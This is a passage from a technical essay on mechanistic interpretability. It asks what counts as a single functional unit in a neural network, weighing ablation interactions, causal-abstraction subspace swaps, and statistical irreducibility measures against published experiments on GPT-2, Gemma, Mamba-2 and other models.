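Ablating the primaries removes their contribution of 2.52, but the margin falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so the documented backups account for only about half of the repair. Part of the rest probably comes from the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the primaries are gone.

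To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so that the backups kept their normal contribution but could not react. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the reaction accounts for some of the repair. The reaction is also gradual. As they scaled the primaries' outputs down to zero in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Random heads showed no such rise.

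The interaction is specific to these heads, and removing other heads that cause a disturbance of similar size does not reproduce it. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primaries in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. The growth in each head's effect identified the backups with a score of 94 per cent when the researchers removed the primaries, but about 40 per cent, which is below chance, when they removed the matched groups instead.

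Normalisation could also explain the growth in the backups' effect, because a transformer rescales its activations at each layer and removing heads changes the scale. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, about 81 per cent of that growth remained.

These results strongly support one part of the view, that single effects can miss something important. Gong and colleagues also prove that choosing a better score would not be enough to fix this. They construct a network in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activation, the same gradient and a single-ablation effect of zero, so only removing the primary component distinguishes them.

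However, the analogy with a subspace is imperfect. A later head's output can change when an earlier head is ablated, but ablating v_1 does not change the activation's coordinate along v_2 at the same layer and token position. Any interaction between the two directions must come from how later layers combine the coordinates. Directions in a subspace can therefore be redundant, but a dormant one cannot become active when another is ablated.

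Interactions can be sub-additive as well as super-additive. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using two datasets for studying gender bias. They subtracted the sum of the two individual effects from the joint effect. The difference ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.0048 for heads and from about −37 to 11 for MLP layers. These ranges come from different datasets, so their sizes can't be compared, but both include positive and negative values. Yan and colleagues conclude that the sum of individual effects does not generally predict the joint effect. The sign of an interaction matters for what kind of unit it could reveal.

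### What AND and OR predict

Suppose a function contributes 1 to the output measure and depends on two parts. In an AND arrangement, the function works only if both parts are intact. In an OR arrangement, either part is enough. For comparison, two separate parts could each contribute 1. The damage from each ablation is then as follows.

| Arrangement | Ablate part 1 | Ablate part 2 | Ablate both | Interaction |
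|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts necessary (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either part sufficient (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Separate contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the function needs both parts (AND), ablating either one destroys it, and ablating the other as well has no further effect. The joint effect is half the sum of the individual effects, so ablation is sub-additive. If either part is enough (OR), ablating one has no effect while the other remains. The function is lost only when both are ablated, so ablation is super-additive.

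People who call something a single unit often mean that its parts depend on each other, as in a lock that needs two keys. This AND arrangement produces a sub-additive result, the opposite of the super-additive result that the view takes as evidence of a unit. A strongly super-additive result suggests that the parts can substitute for each other. In a pure OR arrangement, neither part is necessary if the other is intact.

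The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is such an OR arrangement. The network's output contains a term proportional to q + (1 − q)a, where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is missing, and a is defined the same way for the backup. The expression equals 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if both are missing.

AND and OR also explain why two common experiments can give different results about which parts matter. One removes a part from an intact run, and the other restores a part to a damaged run. With AND, removing either part does all the damage, but restoring only one repairs nothing. The results are reversed with OR, where removing only one part does no damage and restoring either one repairs everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit this explanation to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), but find that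 it does not cover every interaction.

With three parts, the sign of the highest-order interaction no longer shows whether all the parts are necessary or any one is sufficient. If all three are necessary, every ablation does damage of 1, so each pair has an interaction of −1 and the three-way term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. If any one is sufficient, only the triple ablation does damage, so the pairwise terms are 0 and the three-way term is again +1. Distinguishing the two cases also requires looking at the single effects and the pairwise interactions.

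### Sub-additive and mixed results in other networks

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found a nearly uniform sub-additive pattern in Geneformer, a transformer that takes the genes in a single cell as its tokens. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, ablated all seven combinations within each group in 200 cells, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

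For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.75 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Across 5,000 cases, 94.1 per cent of the triplet effects were sub-additive, 5.8 per cent were additive and 0.14 per cent were super-additive. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying a sufficient copy of its pathway's information.

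The truth tables suggest that the features are not each sufficient copies. If they were, removing one would do little while the others remained, and removing all three would do far more than the sum of the individual effects. Instead, the effects are sub-additive, meaning that the first ablation already does much of the damage. This could happen because the later features need several inputs at once, or because there is a limit to how far ablation can change them. The effects of ablating each feature do overlap, but this does not show that the features can replace one another.

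Pairwise interactions are more than enough to explain the fall from 0.75 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets, so the fall does not show that a further kind of redundancy appears with three features. Suppose each single effect is 1. A ratio of 0.75 then gives each pair a joint effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Adding the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions predicts a joint effect of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for the triplet, a ratio of 0.5, which is lower than the measured 0.59. This calculation is rough because it uses averages.

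Kendiukhov's data also include one triplet that mixes features for DNA damage and cell division. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly further from additive than the average for triplets within one pathway. If the strength of an interaction showed which features form a unit, the mixed triplet should have been closer to additive than those within one pathway. A single mixed triplet is weak evidence, but testing the view requires this comparison, so studies of interaction should include more mixed triplets.

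The sign of the interaction can change with the output measure, even when the components stay the same. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed running state through the text instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Its heads are groups of channels that share a gate, which controls how strongly each token writes to that state. They compared 254 "specialist" heads, whose gates respond strongly to the marker that opens a text, with 1,810 "dual" heads, whose gates respond to two kinds of boundary token. They measured the rise in loss, in nats, for predicting newlines and for predicting the first eight tokens of a text.

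| Prediction | Ablate specialists | Ablate dual heads | Sum | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 7.50 | −0.87 | 6.63 | 9.36 |
| First eight tokens | 2.06 | 2.75 | 4.81 | 4.16 |

The interaction is +2.73 for newlines and −0.65 for the first eight tokens. If interaction under ablation reveals a unit, the two sets would form a unit for one prediction but not the other. This could be right, since a network may use the same heads in several ways, but it means that a set of components can be called a unit only for a named behaviour. Jiang and Zhang report these results as point estimates, so the smaller interaction in particular may not be reliable.

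Jiang and Zhang take the super-additive newline result to mean that the two sets are not redundant, whereas Gong and colleagues describe a super-additive set as a redundant module. Removing the specialists alone raises the loss by 7.50 nats, so the dual heads are clearly not full substitutes for them. But removing the dual heads lowers the loss by 0.87 nats when the specialists are present and raises it by 1.86 when they are absent. The dual heads may therefore take over a small part of the specialists' function, or they may do something that interferes with the specialists and helps only in their absence, and the total interaction is the same in both cases.

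In a further experiment in the same paper, Jiang and Zhang chose another 254 heads, this time those with the strongest gate activations. This set shared only 13 heads with the specialists, but ablating it raised the newline loss by 7.49 nats, almost exactly as much as ablating the specialists did. If the two sets were simple substitutes, ablating either one alone would have raised the loss only slightly. Both seem to contain something that newline prediction needs, so finding one necessary set does not rule out others.

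Substitution and dependence can also occur together in one network. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) analysed a small transformer with 16 attention heads that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collider, came from a top quark. They kept only a few heads and measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. One head from the first layer was enough for 88.6 per cent of the full model's AUC.

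When Rai and Ganguly added a particular second-layer head as the fifth of six, the AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.947, more than at any earlier step. They conclude that this head works well only when earlier heads supply its input, an AND-like dependence. Removing either the first-layer head or the second-layer head alone from the full model did almost equal damage (1.49 and 1.47), which would also fit an AND arrangement. But Rai and Ganguly added the heads in only one order, and the gain from each head depends on the order.

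In the same model, 200 random sets of six heads had an average AUC of 0.869, and eight of them matched or beat the chosen circuit's 0.953. Quite different groups of heads can therefore do most of the task, even though some individual heads depend on others.

### Signs between groups in the indirect-object circuit

Interactions are easier to interpret when other evidence already shows what the components do. The indirect-object circuit is useful for this because earlier research had sorted its heads by function. Some early heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, so that they copy the remaining name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between these groups by replacing head outputs with those from prompts in which no name is repeated.

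| Heads | Interaction | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads and earlier heads (36 pairs) | −0.004 to −0.503 | One supplies the other's input |
| Name movers and backup L10H2 | +0.26 | Backup matters more without them |
| Name movers and backups L10H10, L10H1, L9H0 | at most 0.02 in size | Similar function, little interaction |
| Name movers and backup L11H2 | +0.60 | Harmful head becomes helpful |
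| S-inhibition heads and negative name movers (8 pairs) | positive | Harm depends on S-inhibition |

(L10H2 stands for head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero.)

The 36 negative pairs, whose confidence intervals all exclude zero, fit the AND pattern well. An S-inhibition head contributes less without the positions an earlier head supplies, and those positions are less useful without the S-inhibition head. These heads carry out successive steps of one procedure, so they are a natural candidate for a functional unit, but a search of the circuit for super-additive sets would miss them.

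L10H2 fits the OR pattern. Ablating it lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers are removed. But three of the four backups that behave most like name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so similar behaviour does not guarantee an interaction. The order of computation may partly explain this. L9H0 is in the same layer as the strongest name mover, L9H9, so it cannot respond to L9H9's removal.

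The results for the negative name movers fit neither pattern. All eight of their interactions with S-inhibition heads are positive because the harm they do, which is to lower the score for the right name, depends on S-inhibition. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, that harm falls from 1.25 to 0.62 for one negative name mover and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other. A positive interaction normally suggests substitution, but a negative name mover cannot do the job of an S-inhibition head.

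A small example shows how this produces a positive sign. Suppose an enabling part adds 2 to the output, and a harmful part subtracts 1 only when the enabling part is working. The intact output is 1. Ablating the enabling part lowers it to 0, so the damage is 1. Ablating the harmful part raises it to 2, so the damage is −1. Ablating both gives 0, so the damage is 1. The interaction is 1 − (1 − 1) = +1, the same as for OR, although neither part can replace the other.

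The large interaction of 1.83 that Erramilli found between the primary and negative name movers probably has a similar origin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of the negative name movers, L10H7, stops harming the task and begins to help it, by 0.27, once the name movers are removed. So even among heads with known functions, a positive interaction can mean either that one part backs up another or that one interferes with the other. The effect of removing each part alone can help distinguish these cases, since a part whose removal improves the output is not simply an idle backup.

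### Whether substitutes can form one unit

A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that parts which substitute for each other may still be one module. A person can live with one kidney, but it is reasonable to treat both kidneys as one system for filtering blood. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour has to remove every part that can produce it, so the whole redundant set is the right target. On this reply, super-additivity does reveal a unit, defined by shared function instead of mutual dependence.

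The name movers and their backups are a good example because there is separate evidence that they do similar work. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends to the right name from the position where the model answers, without ablating anything. On average, the backups attended to it 5.8 times as strongly as other heads. This attention score alone ranked a backup above another head 96 per cent of the time, and it was almost unrelated to the score based on ablation. The case for one module is stronger with this evidence than with the ratio of 1.9 alone.

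But the reply makes the criterion much weaker. If super-additive parts form a unit because they do the same job, and sub-additive parts form one because they depend on each other, then any interaction counts as evidence of a unit. In GPT-2 small, the interaction between the indirect-object circuit and the 118 heads outside it is −2.52, larger than most of those within the circuit, so the criterion would join them and put nearly the whole network into one unit.

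Additivity is also weaker evidence of separate functions than the view requires. Suppose two directions each carry half of the same signal, and later layers add the halves. Ablating either direction removes half the signal and ablating both removes all of it, so the effects are additive even though both directions carry the same variable. Similarly, the effects of the three primary name movers are nearly additive, which alone would suggest three separate contributions, but all three copy the same name to the output.

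## The view that a unit is whatever carries one causal variable

One could call the name movers a unit because of what they carry, regardless of the sum of their ablation effects. Researchers who use causal abstraction judge a learned subspace this way, counting it as one unit if swapping all of it between inputs has the same effect on the network's output as changing one variable would have on the output of an explicit algorithm.

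### What the criterion requires

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues formalize this view with a map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the algorithm. For a learned subspace, the map groups patterns of coordinates by the value they stand for. Every pattern that stands for "the left pair matches" belongs to the group True, and later layers must treat all of these patterns alike. If two inputs produce the same pattern but give the variable different values, the alignment has already failed.

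The map applies to all k coordinates together, so an individual direction need not mean anything on its own. Whether the directions' effects add is also irrelevant, even when each direction carries a different part of the variable. Suppose one coordinate holds the tens of a number, another holds the ones, and later layers add them. For the number 52, zeroing the first coordinate lowers the output by 50, zeroing the second lowers it by 2, and zeroing both lowers it by 52. The effects are exactly additive, but replacing both coordinates with those from a source input inserts the source's number, so the subspace carries the variable "the number".

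Geiger and colleagues also explain why ablation cannot replace the swap. An ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it. An algorithm that describes an ablation needs only a variable for whether the concept was erased, and has no variable for the concept itself or the values it can take.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

The criterion applies to subspaces of any size, so the experimenter has to find a suitable dimension k. The simplest way is a rank sweep, in which the experimenter trains a subspace at each of several values of k and compares their interchange accuracy.

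*Beyond the Readout* did this for Gemma4-12B, which added or subtracted numbers shown as text or as an image. The swap was meant to replace the model's answer with the source's. The experimenters tested three subspace sizes and chose the smallest that kept at least 90 per cent of the accuracy reached with 32 dimensions in all four conditions. Sixteen dimensions fell short in two conditions, so they used 22 of the 3,840 available. The final subspaces produced the source's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of swaps. The choice of 22 depends on the threshold and the sizes tested, and 18 or 20 dimensions might also have been enough.

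Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the sweep with training. A state with 1,024 dimensions would in principle need a separate run for every k from 1 to 1,024. Their method, boundless DAS, puts the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and learns a boundary b between those that the swap copies and those that it leaves alone. During training the boundary is soft, and each coordinate takes a weighted mixture of the source and base values. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate, the source's weight at coordinate i is approximately

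m_i = 1 / (1 + e^{−(b − i)/β})

With b = 20 and β = 1, the weight is 0.88 for the 18th coordinate, 0.50 for the 20th and 0.12 for the 22nd. Because the weights change smoothly with b, gradient descent can adjust the boundary together with the rotation. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundary, and the final test rounds every weight to 0 or 1. The stated loss measures only the mismatch with the algorithm's answers and has no penalty for size, so the boundary need not settle at the smallest k that works.

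Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca had to answer yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise. Two algorithms reached an interchange accuracy at or above Alpaca's task accuracy of 85 per cent. One had a single variable for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, and the other had a separate variable for each bound. Two other algorithms, one based on the midpoint of the range and one on the range as a whole, peaked at about 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a random rotation.

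The test separated good algorithms from bad ones, but it could not distinguish the one-variable algorithm from the two-variable one, because the first is a coarser description of the second. It also provides little evidence about the relative sizes of the two variables, since Wu and colleagues gave them subspaces of equal width for simplicity.

### What a rank sweep can show

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent whether an answer is correct. They argue that, of three common interventions, only the DAS rank sweep bounds how many dimensions a variable occupies.

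The first intervention was steering, which adds a multiple of the learned direction to the activations. In Qwen2-7B this lowered the error rate from 61 to 52 per cent, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The learned direction therefore affects the output, but other directions might too.

The second was erasure. Removing the correctness direction lowered the AUC of a classifier for correct answers to about 0.5 (chance) in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. This conclusion concerns what a classifier can read, so it leaves open whether the network needs the direction to answer. The result also doesn't limit the number of dimensions, because removing one direction can in theory hide a two-valued concept from a linear classifier whether its representation has one dimension or eight.

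For the third intervention, Cho and colleagues trained DAS subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions at one layer in each of five models. The score peaked at five dimensions in GPT-2, one in GPT-2 Large and three in the other models. At 32 dimensions, it was 0.009 to 0.034 lower than at its peak. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models.

Cho and colleagues are right that steering and erasing a single direction cannot limit the number of dimensions. The limit comes from varying k, which is also possible with other methods. However, the reported scores are AUCs, and a high AUC does not guarantee that a swap changes the output as predicted. Up to five dimensions could also carry several variables, and Cho and colleagues do not settle what the dimensions encode.

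### A carry in half the state

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used boundless DAS to look for the addition carry in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from before and after its later stages of training. The learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions. This might suggest that a single bit, carry or no carry, occupies about half the state.

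But these subspaces fail the swap test. The swap produced the predicted answer on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6 per cent) for the earlier checkpoint and on eight (12.5 per cent) for the later one. In the earlier checkpoint, it also changed digits that should have stayed the same in more than a third of cases. On the causal-variable view, neither subspace is a unit, so the boundaries of these failed alignments don't measure a unit's size.

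Linear classifiers could read the incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Dalton also copied entire activations at eight successive tokens, without training anything, and never got the predicted answer on the controlled pairs. The models may spread the carry over more tokens or layers, or they may not use a carry the way the textbook algorithm does.

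Suppose a subspace of 2,100 dimensions had passed. Under the definition, it could count as one unit, with a vast number of patterns sorted into two groups. But half the state could also hold much other information, such as the digits being added, and the swap would copy all of it. The test could succeed only if this other information did not affect the output or was already the same in the base and source. Some of it would have been the same anyway, because Dalton matched the pairs on the preceding output digit and the outgoing carry.

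As the subspace's dimension k grows, swapping it becomes more like patching the whole state. Success in whole-state patching shows only that the relevant information is somewhere in the state, so calling a very large subspace one unit would require evidence that much smaller subspaces fail on the same pairs. The 22-dimensional subspace for numbers is a far more specific finding because it makes up only 0.6 per cent of the state's dimensions.

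### Two variables swapped together

Even a small subspace that passes perfectly may hold two variables, because swapping the whole subspace always moves them together. Consider a network that reads three bits, A, B and C, and answers True if A equals B and C is 1. At one layer, the coordinates a, b and c hold the three bits. Later layers treat any coordinate above ½ as 1 and any other as 0, then compute the answer. A researcher suspects that by this layer the network has already computed a variable M, whether A equals B, and tests the plane spanned by the a and b directions.

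The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. After each swap, the network answers True exactly when the source's A and B are equal and the base's C is 1. In the algorithm, setting M to the source's value gives the same answer, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. But the network has not yet compared A with B at this layer, and the plane holds two independent bits.

A rank sweep would not reveal the problem. Suppose the swap copies only the coordinate along one direction (u₁, u₂) in the plane. If A and B are both 0 in the base and the source is (1, 0), the swap adds u₁² to a and u₁u₂ to b. Since u₁u₂ is never above ½, later layers compute that the bits are unequal only if u₁² is above ½. For the source (0, 1), u₂² must be above ½. The two squares sum to 1, so no single direction works for both sources. The sweep would correctly show that two dimensions are necessary, but a researcher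 could wrongly infer that they form an indivisible representation of M.

Taking a from one source and b from another reveals the two bits. If both coordinates carried M, or one carried M and the other carried nothing, combining two sources in which M is true would always leave M true. With C = 1, the network instead outputs the following.

| Source 1 (A, B) | Source 2 (A, B) | Combined (a, b) | Answer |
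|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | True |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | False |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | True |

An algorithm with separate variables for A and B predicts the answer for all 512 combinations of a base and two sources. The subspace that Geiger and colleagues found in the sentence task similarly held the two words rather than the relation between them.

The theory already includes swaps from several sources. For a version of the matching task with three shapes and 81 possible inputs, *Causal Abstraction* counts 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 with two. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also gives each variable its own subspace and source. These tests check variables the researcher has already named, so finding hidden parts of one variable requires mixing sources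 inside that variable's subspace.

*Beyond the Readout* split its 22 dimensions for numbers into nine that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that it cannot read at that step. It then combined the nine-dimensional part from a run with one answer, such as 52, with the 13-dimensional part from a run with another, such as 57. Gemma wrote the second answer in 69 per cent of cases and the first in 4 per cent. When the two answers differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, it wrote the hybrid (here 57) in 52 per cent of cases. The subspace therefore has one part that mainly controls the digit being written and another that mainly controls the next, even though it carries "the answer" when swapped whole.

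When a 22-dimensional subspace in the same model was divided differently, the 11 directions most closely aligned with periodic number patterns recovered about 23 per cent of the swap's full effect, and the other 11 recovered about 7 per cent. Only the two halves together recovered all of it. The low scores for the halves are compatible with separate variables, though they could look like evidence of an indivisible unit, because the score counts an answer only if every digit is right. For example, swapping the 13-dimensional part alone produced the source's complete answer in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases, although the mixed swaps show that this part strongly controls the second digit.

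Defenders of the causal-variable view can reply that M is still a legitimate variable. Their theory lets one merge variables, so if an algorithm with A and B describes the network, an algorithm with a single four-valued variable for the pair does too. One can then merge the four values into "equal" and "unequal", as long as later layers treat the merged values alike. In the example, the algorithm with M and the one with A and B both describe the network, but the second is more detailed.

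This is a good defence of the label M, but it weakens the criterion as a test of unity. If one can merge any two variables, a subspace that carries several variables also carries one merged variable, and the number of units depends on the chosen algorithm. To call the subspace a single unit in a stronger sense, one would need to show that no more detailed algorithm divides it, which swapping the whole subspace cannot do.

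### Failures hidden by an average

Interchange accuracy is an average over pairs of inputs, so it can be high even if the alignment fails on some inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) record the result for each pair in an interchangeability graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers for every variable in the algorithm. If all the inputs in a group are joined to each other, the alignment works throughout that group. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so they search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are joined.

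Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each part is true or false. At one early site, DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the final answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. The graph divided the inputs into those where "o₁ and o₂" is false and those where it is true. Accuracy was high for pairs of inputs from the same group and low for pairs from different groups. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer equals o₃, so a subspace that tracks only o₃ can appear to carry the answer.

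A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the subspace carries only o₃, and o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time. If o₃ is true in the source, the network and the algorithm both answer True after the swap. If it is false, the network uses the base's value of "o₁ and o₂" while the algorithm uses the source's, and these two values agree in 10 of 16 cases. The expected accuracy is ½ + ½ × 10/16, or 0.81. A subspace that carries o₃ perfectly would therefore look much like one that carries the answer imperfectly.

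A subspace learned in Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city did far worse, with 14.3 per cent accuracy on held-out tests and only about 10 per cent of pairs in the graph joined. Yet swaps among English-speaking cities, and among Spanish-speaking cities, succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. These successes are weak evidence that the subspace carries language, because a swap between two cities with the same language should leave the answer unchanged, and so would succeed even if the subspace carried nothing.

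A group of inputs can provide evidence for an alignment only if the variable takes different values within that group. In the logic task, the group where "o₁ and o₂" is false meets this condition because o₃ varies. In the other group the answer is always True, so success there is not evidence for the alignment.

Li and colleagues used the failures to improve the algorithm. They added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula. The objection therefore applies more to relying on average scores than to the causal-variable criterion itself. However, the method still needs an initial hypothesis and has mostly been tried on algorithms with one variable. It would also miss the two bits in the A, B and C example, because every whole swap succeeds there and so the graph joins every pair of inputs. Only swapping the parts separately reveals the two bits.

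## The view that a unit is what cannot be split

Swapping the whole plane always moved bits A and B together, but taking its two coordinates from different inputs separated the bits. This suggests a stricter standard, under which a subspace is one unit only if it has no separable parts. The standard can be applied statistically, by looking at how the coordinates vary across inputs, or functionally, by damaging each part and seeing which abilities suffer.

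### Statistical irreducibility

The most precise version of the statistical form comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They start from a cloud of points f, one for each input on which a feature is active. For a learned subspace, each point would be the activation's k coordinates. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift turn the coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

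- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so the two groups are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where the two terms never overlap. On a share w of the inputs, b is exactly zero and only a varies. A feature for breeds of dog, with one direction per breed and one breed active at a time, would be a mixture.

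Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum is over rotations and I is the mutual information, which is zero for independent groups and grows with how much one group reveals about the other. Despite its name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. For a two-dimensional cloud, the researchers try 1,000 angles. At each angle they sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid, compute I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] over the cells, and keep the smallest value.

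In the plane with the bits A and B, if the bits are independent and equally often 0 and 1, the cloud has four equally likely points at the corners of a square. At most angles, all four points have different values on each axis, so either coordinate determines the other and I is 2 bits. I is 1 bit at 45 degrees and 0 when the axes line up with A and B, so the index is 0 and the plane counts as reducible.

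The second measure, the ε-mixture index, is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c. It finds the thin band, at any angle and position, that holds the largest share of the points. A high value suggests a mixture. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and find the band by gradient descent, with a soft edge that sharpens during 10,000 steps. The index has no natural cut-off. In their artificial examples, they judge a cloud with 18 per cent of its points in the band unlikely to be a mixture and one with 26 per cent likely to be one. A perfectly even ring, which is the standard picture of an irreducible feature, would score about 22 per cent.

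### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues used the two indices to search GPT-2 small. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They then averaged each index over the planes formed by neighbouring principal components and ranked the clusters by the product of S and 1 − M. The clusters for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. In each cluster, the days, years or months lie in order around a circle in one plane.

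The high rank of the days is less informative than it looks. Seven points in a plane can have independent coordinates only if they form a complete grid, and because seven is prime, that grid must be a single line. Any other arrangement of the seven days is inseparable in the strict sense, whether or not it is a circle. The index detects that one variable with seven values takes up two dimensions.

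The indices also can't show whether the network uses the circle. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. GPT-2, which has the circle, answered eight correctly, where guessing would give seven. It may use the circle for something else.

The evidence that models use the plane comes from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the questions. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the day's token, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a prompt with the other day. They also moved the activation to points all over the disc and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. This is better evidence than either index that later layers read the two dimensions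 together, because the angle depends on both coordinates.

### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a variable with many more values: the number of characters so far in the current line of text. A language model needs to track this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They averaged the early-layer activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace out a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance.

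The model stores the count along a curve that bends through a few dimensions, even though a linear probe can predict the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one direction would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, while 150 perpendicular directions would be wasteful, so the curve is a compromise.

Two experiments tested the subspace. In the first, zero-ablating the leading components did much more damage than ablating a random subspace of the same dimension, but only when the next token was a newline. The second used a prompt whose last word ended at character 42 and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

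The six coordinates of the curve all depend on one number, so they cannot vary independently. But this is partly a result of how the researchers found the subspace. Averaging activations with the same count removes most of what varies independently of the count, so a second variable in the same six dimensions would barely show up in the curve. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace is not generally dedicated to the features that span it. They consider the ablation more justified here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share the space.

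### Partitioning activation space without labels

The methods described so far start from a cluster or variable that someone has chosen. Neighbour distance minimisation instead divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent as possible. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduced the method.

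1. Rotate the activations with an orthogonal matrix and cut the coordinates into equal blocks, of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 small.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour among a large sample of other activations.
3. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their combined dimension. Merge pairs above a threshold, and continue training until no pair exceeds it.

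Short distances between neighbouring activations indicate a good partition. For example, suppose a plane holds three features, a perpendicular axis holds two more, and only one feature from each group is active at a time. The activations projected onto the plane fall on three lines and have close neighbours. A partition that mixes the two groups spreads the same points over a wider area. More generally, short neighbour distances indicate low entropy within each block. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so lowering the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers the dependence between the blocks.

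In a toy network that packs 40 features from two such groups into 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, as two six-dimensional subspaces. Huang and Hahn also ran five tests on GPT-2, based on known circuits. In each test, they replaced one kind of information, such as the identity of the previous token, in one subspace at a time. They summarised the effects with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of it. The average was 0.71 for the method's subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of autoencoder features, and 0.21 for random ones. In a test on comparing years, replacing the information in one 64-dimensional subspace out of 13 lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5 points.

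The researchers also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can complete a later sentence with "Literature", copied from the prompt, or "Physics", recalled from training. It normally copied about 60 per cent of the time, but it always copied when the researchers replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, whom the model knows nothing about. Altering only the first mention of the name, which disrupts copying, had no such effect through this subspace. A different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying but not for recall. The method had used no information about this task, so the result is a success for the statistical approach.

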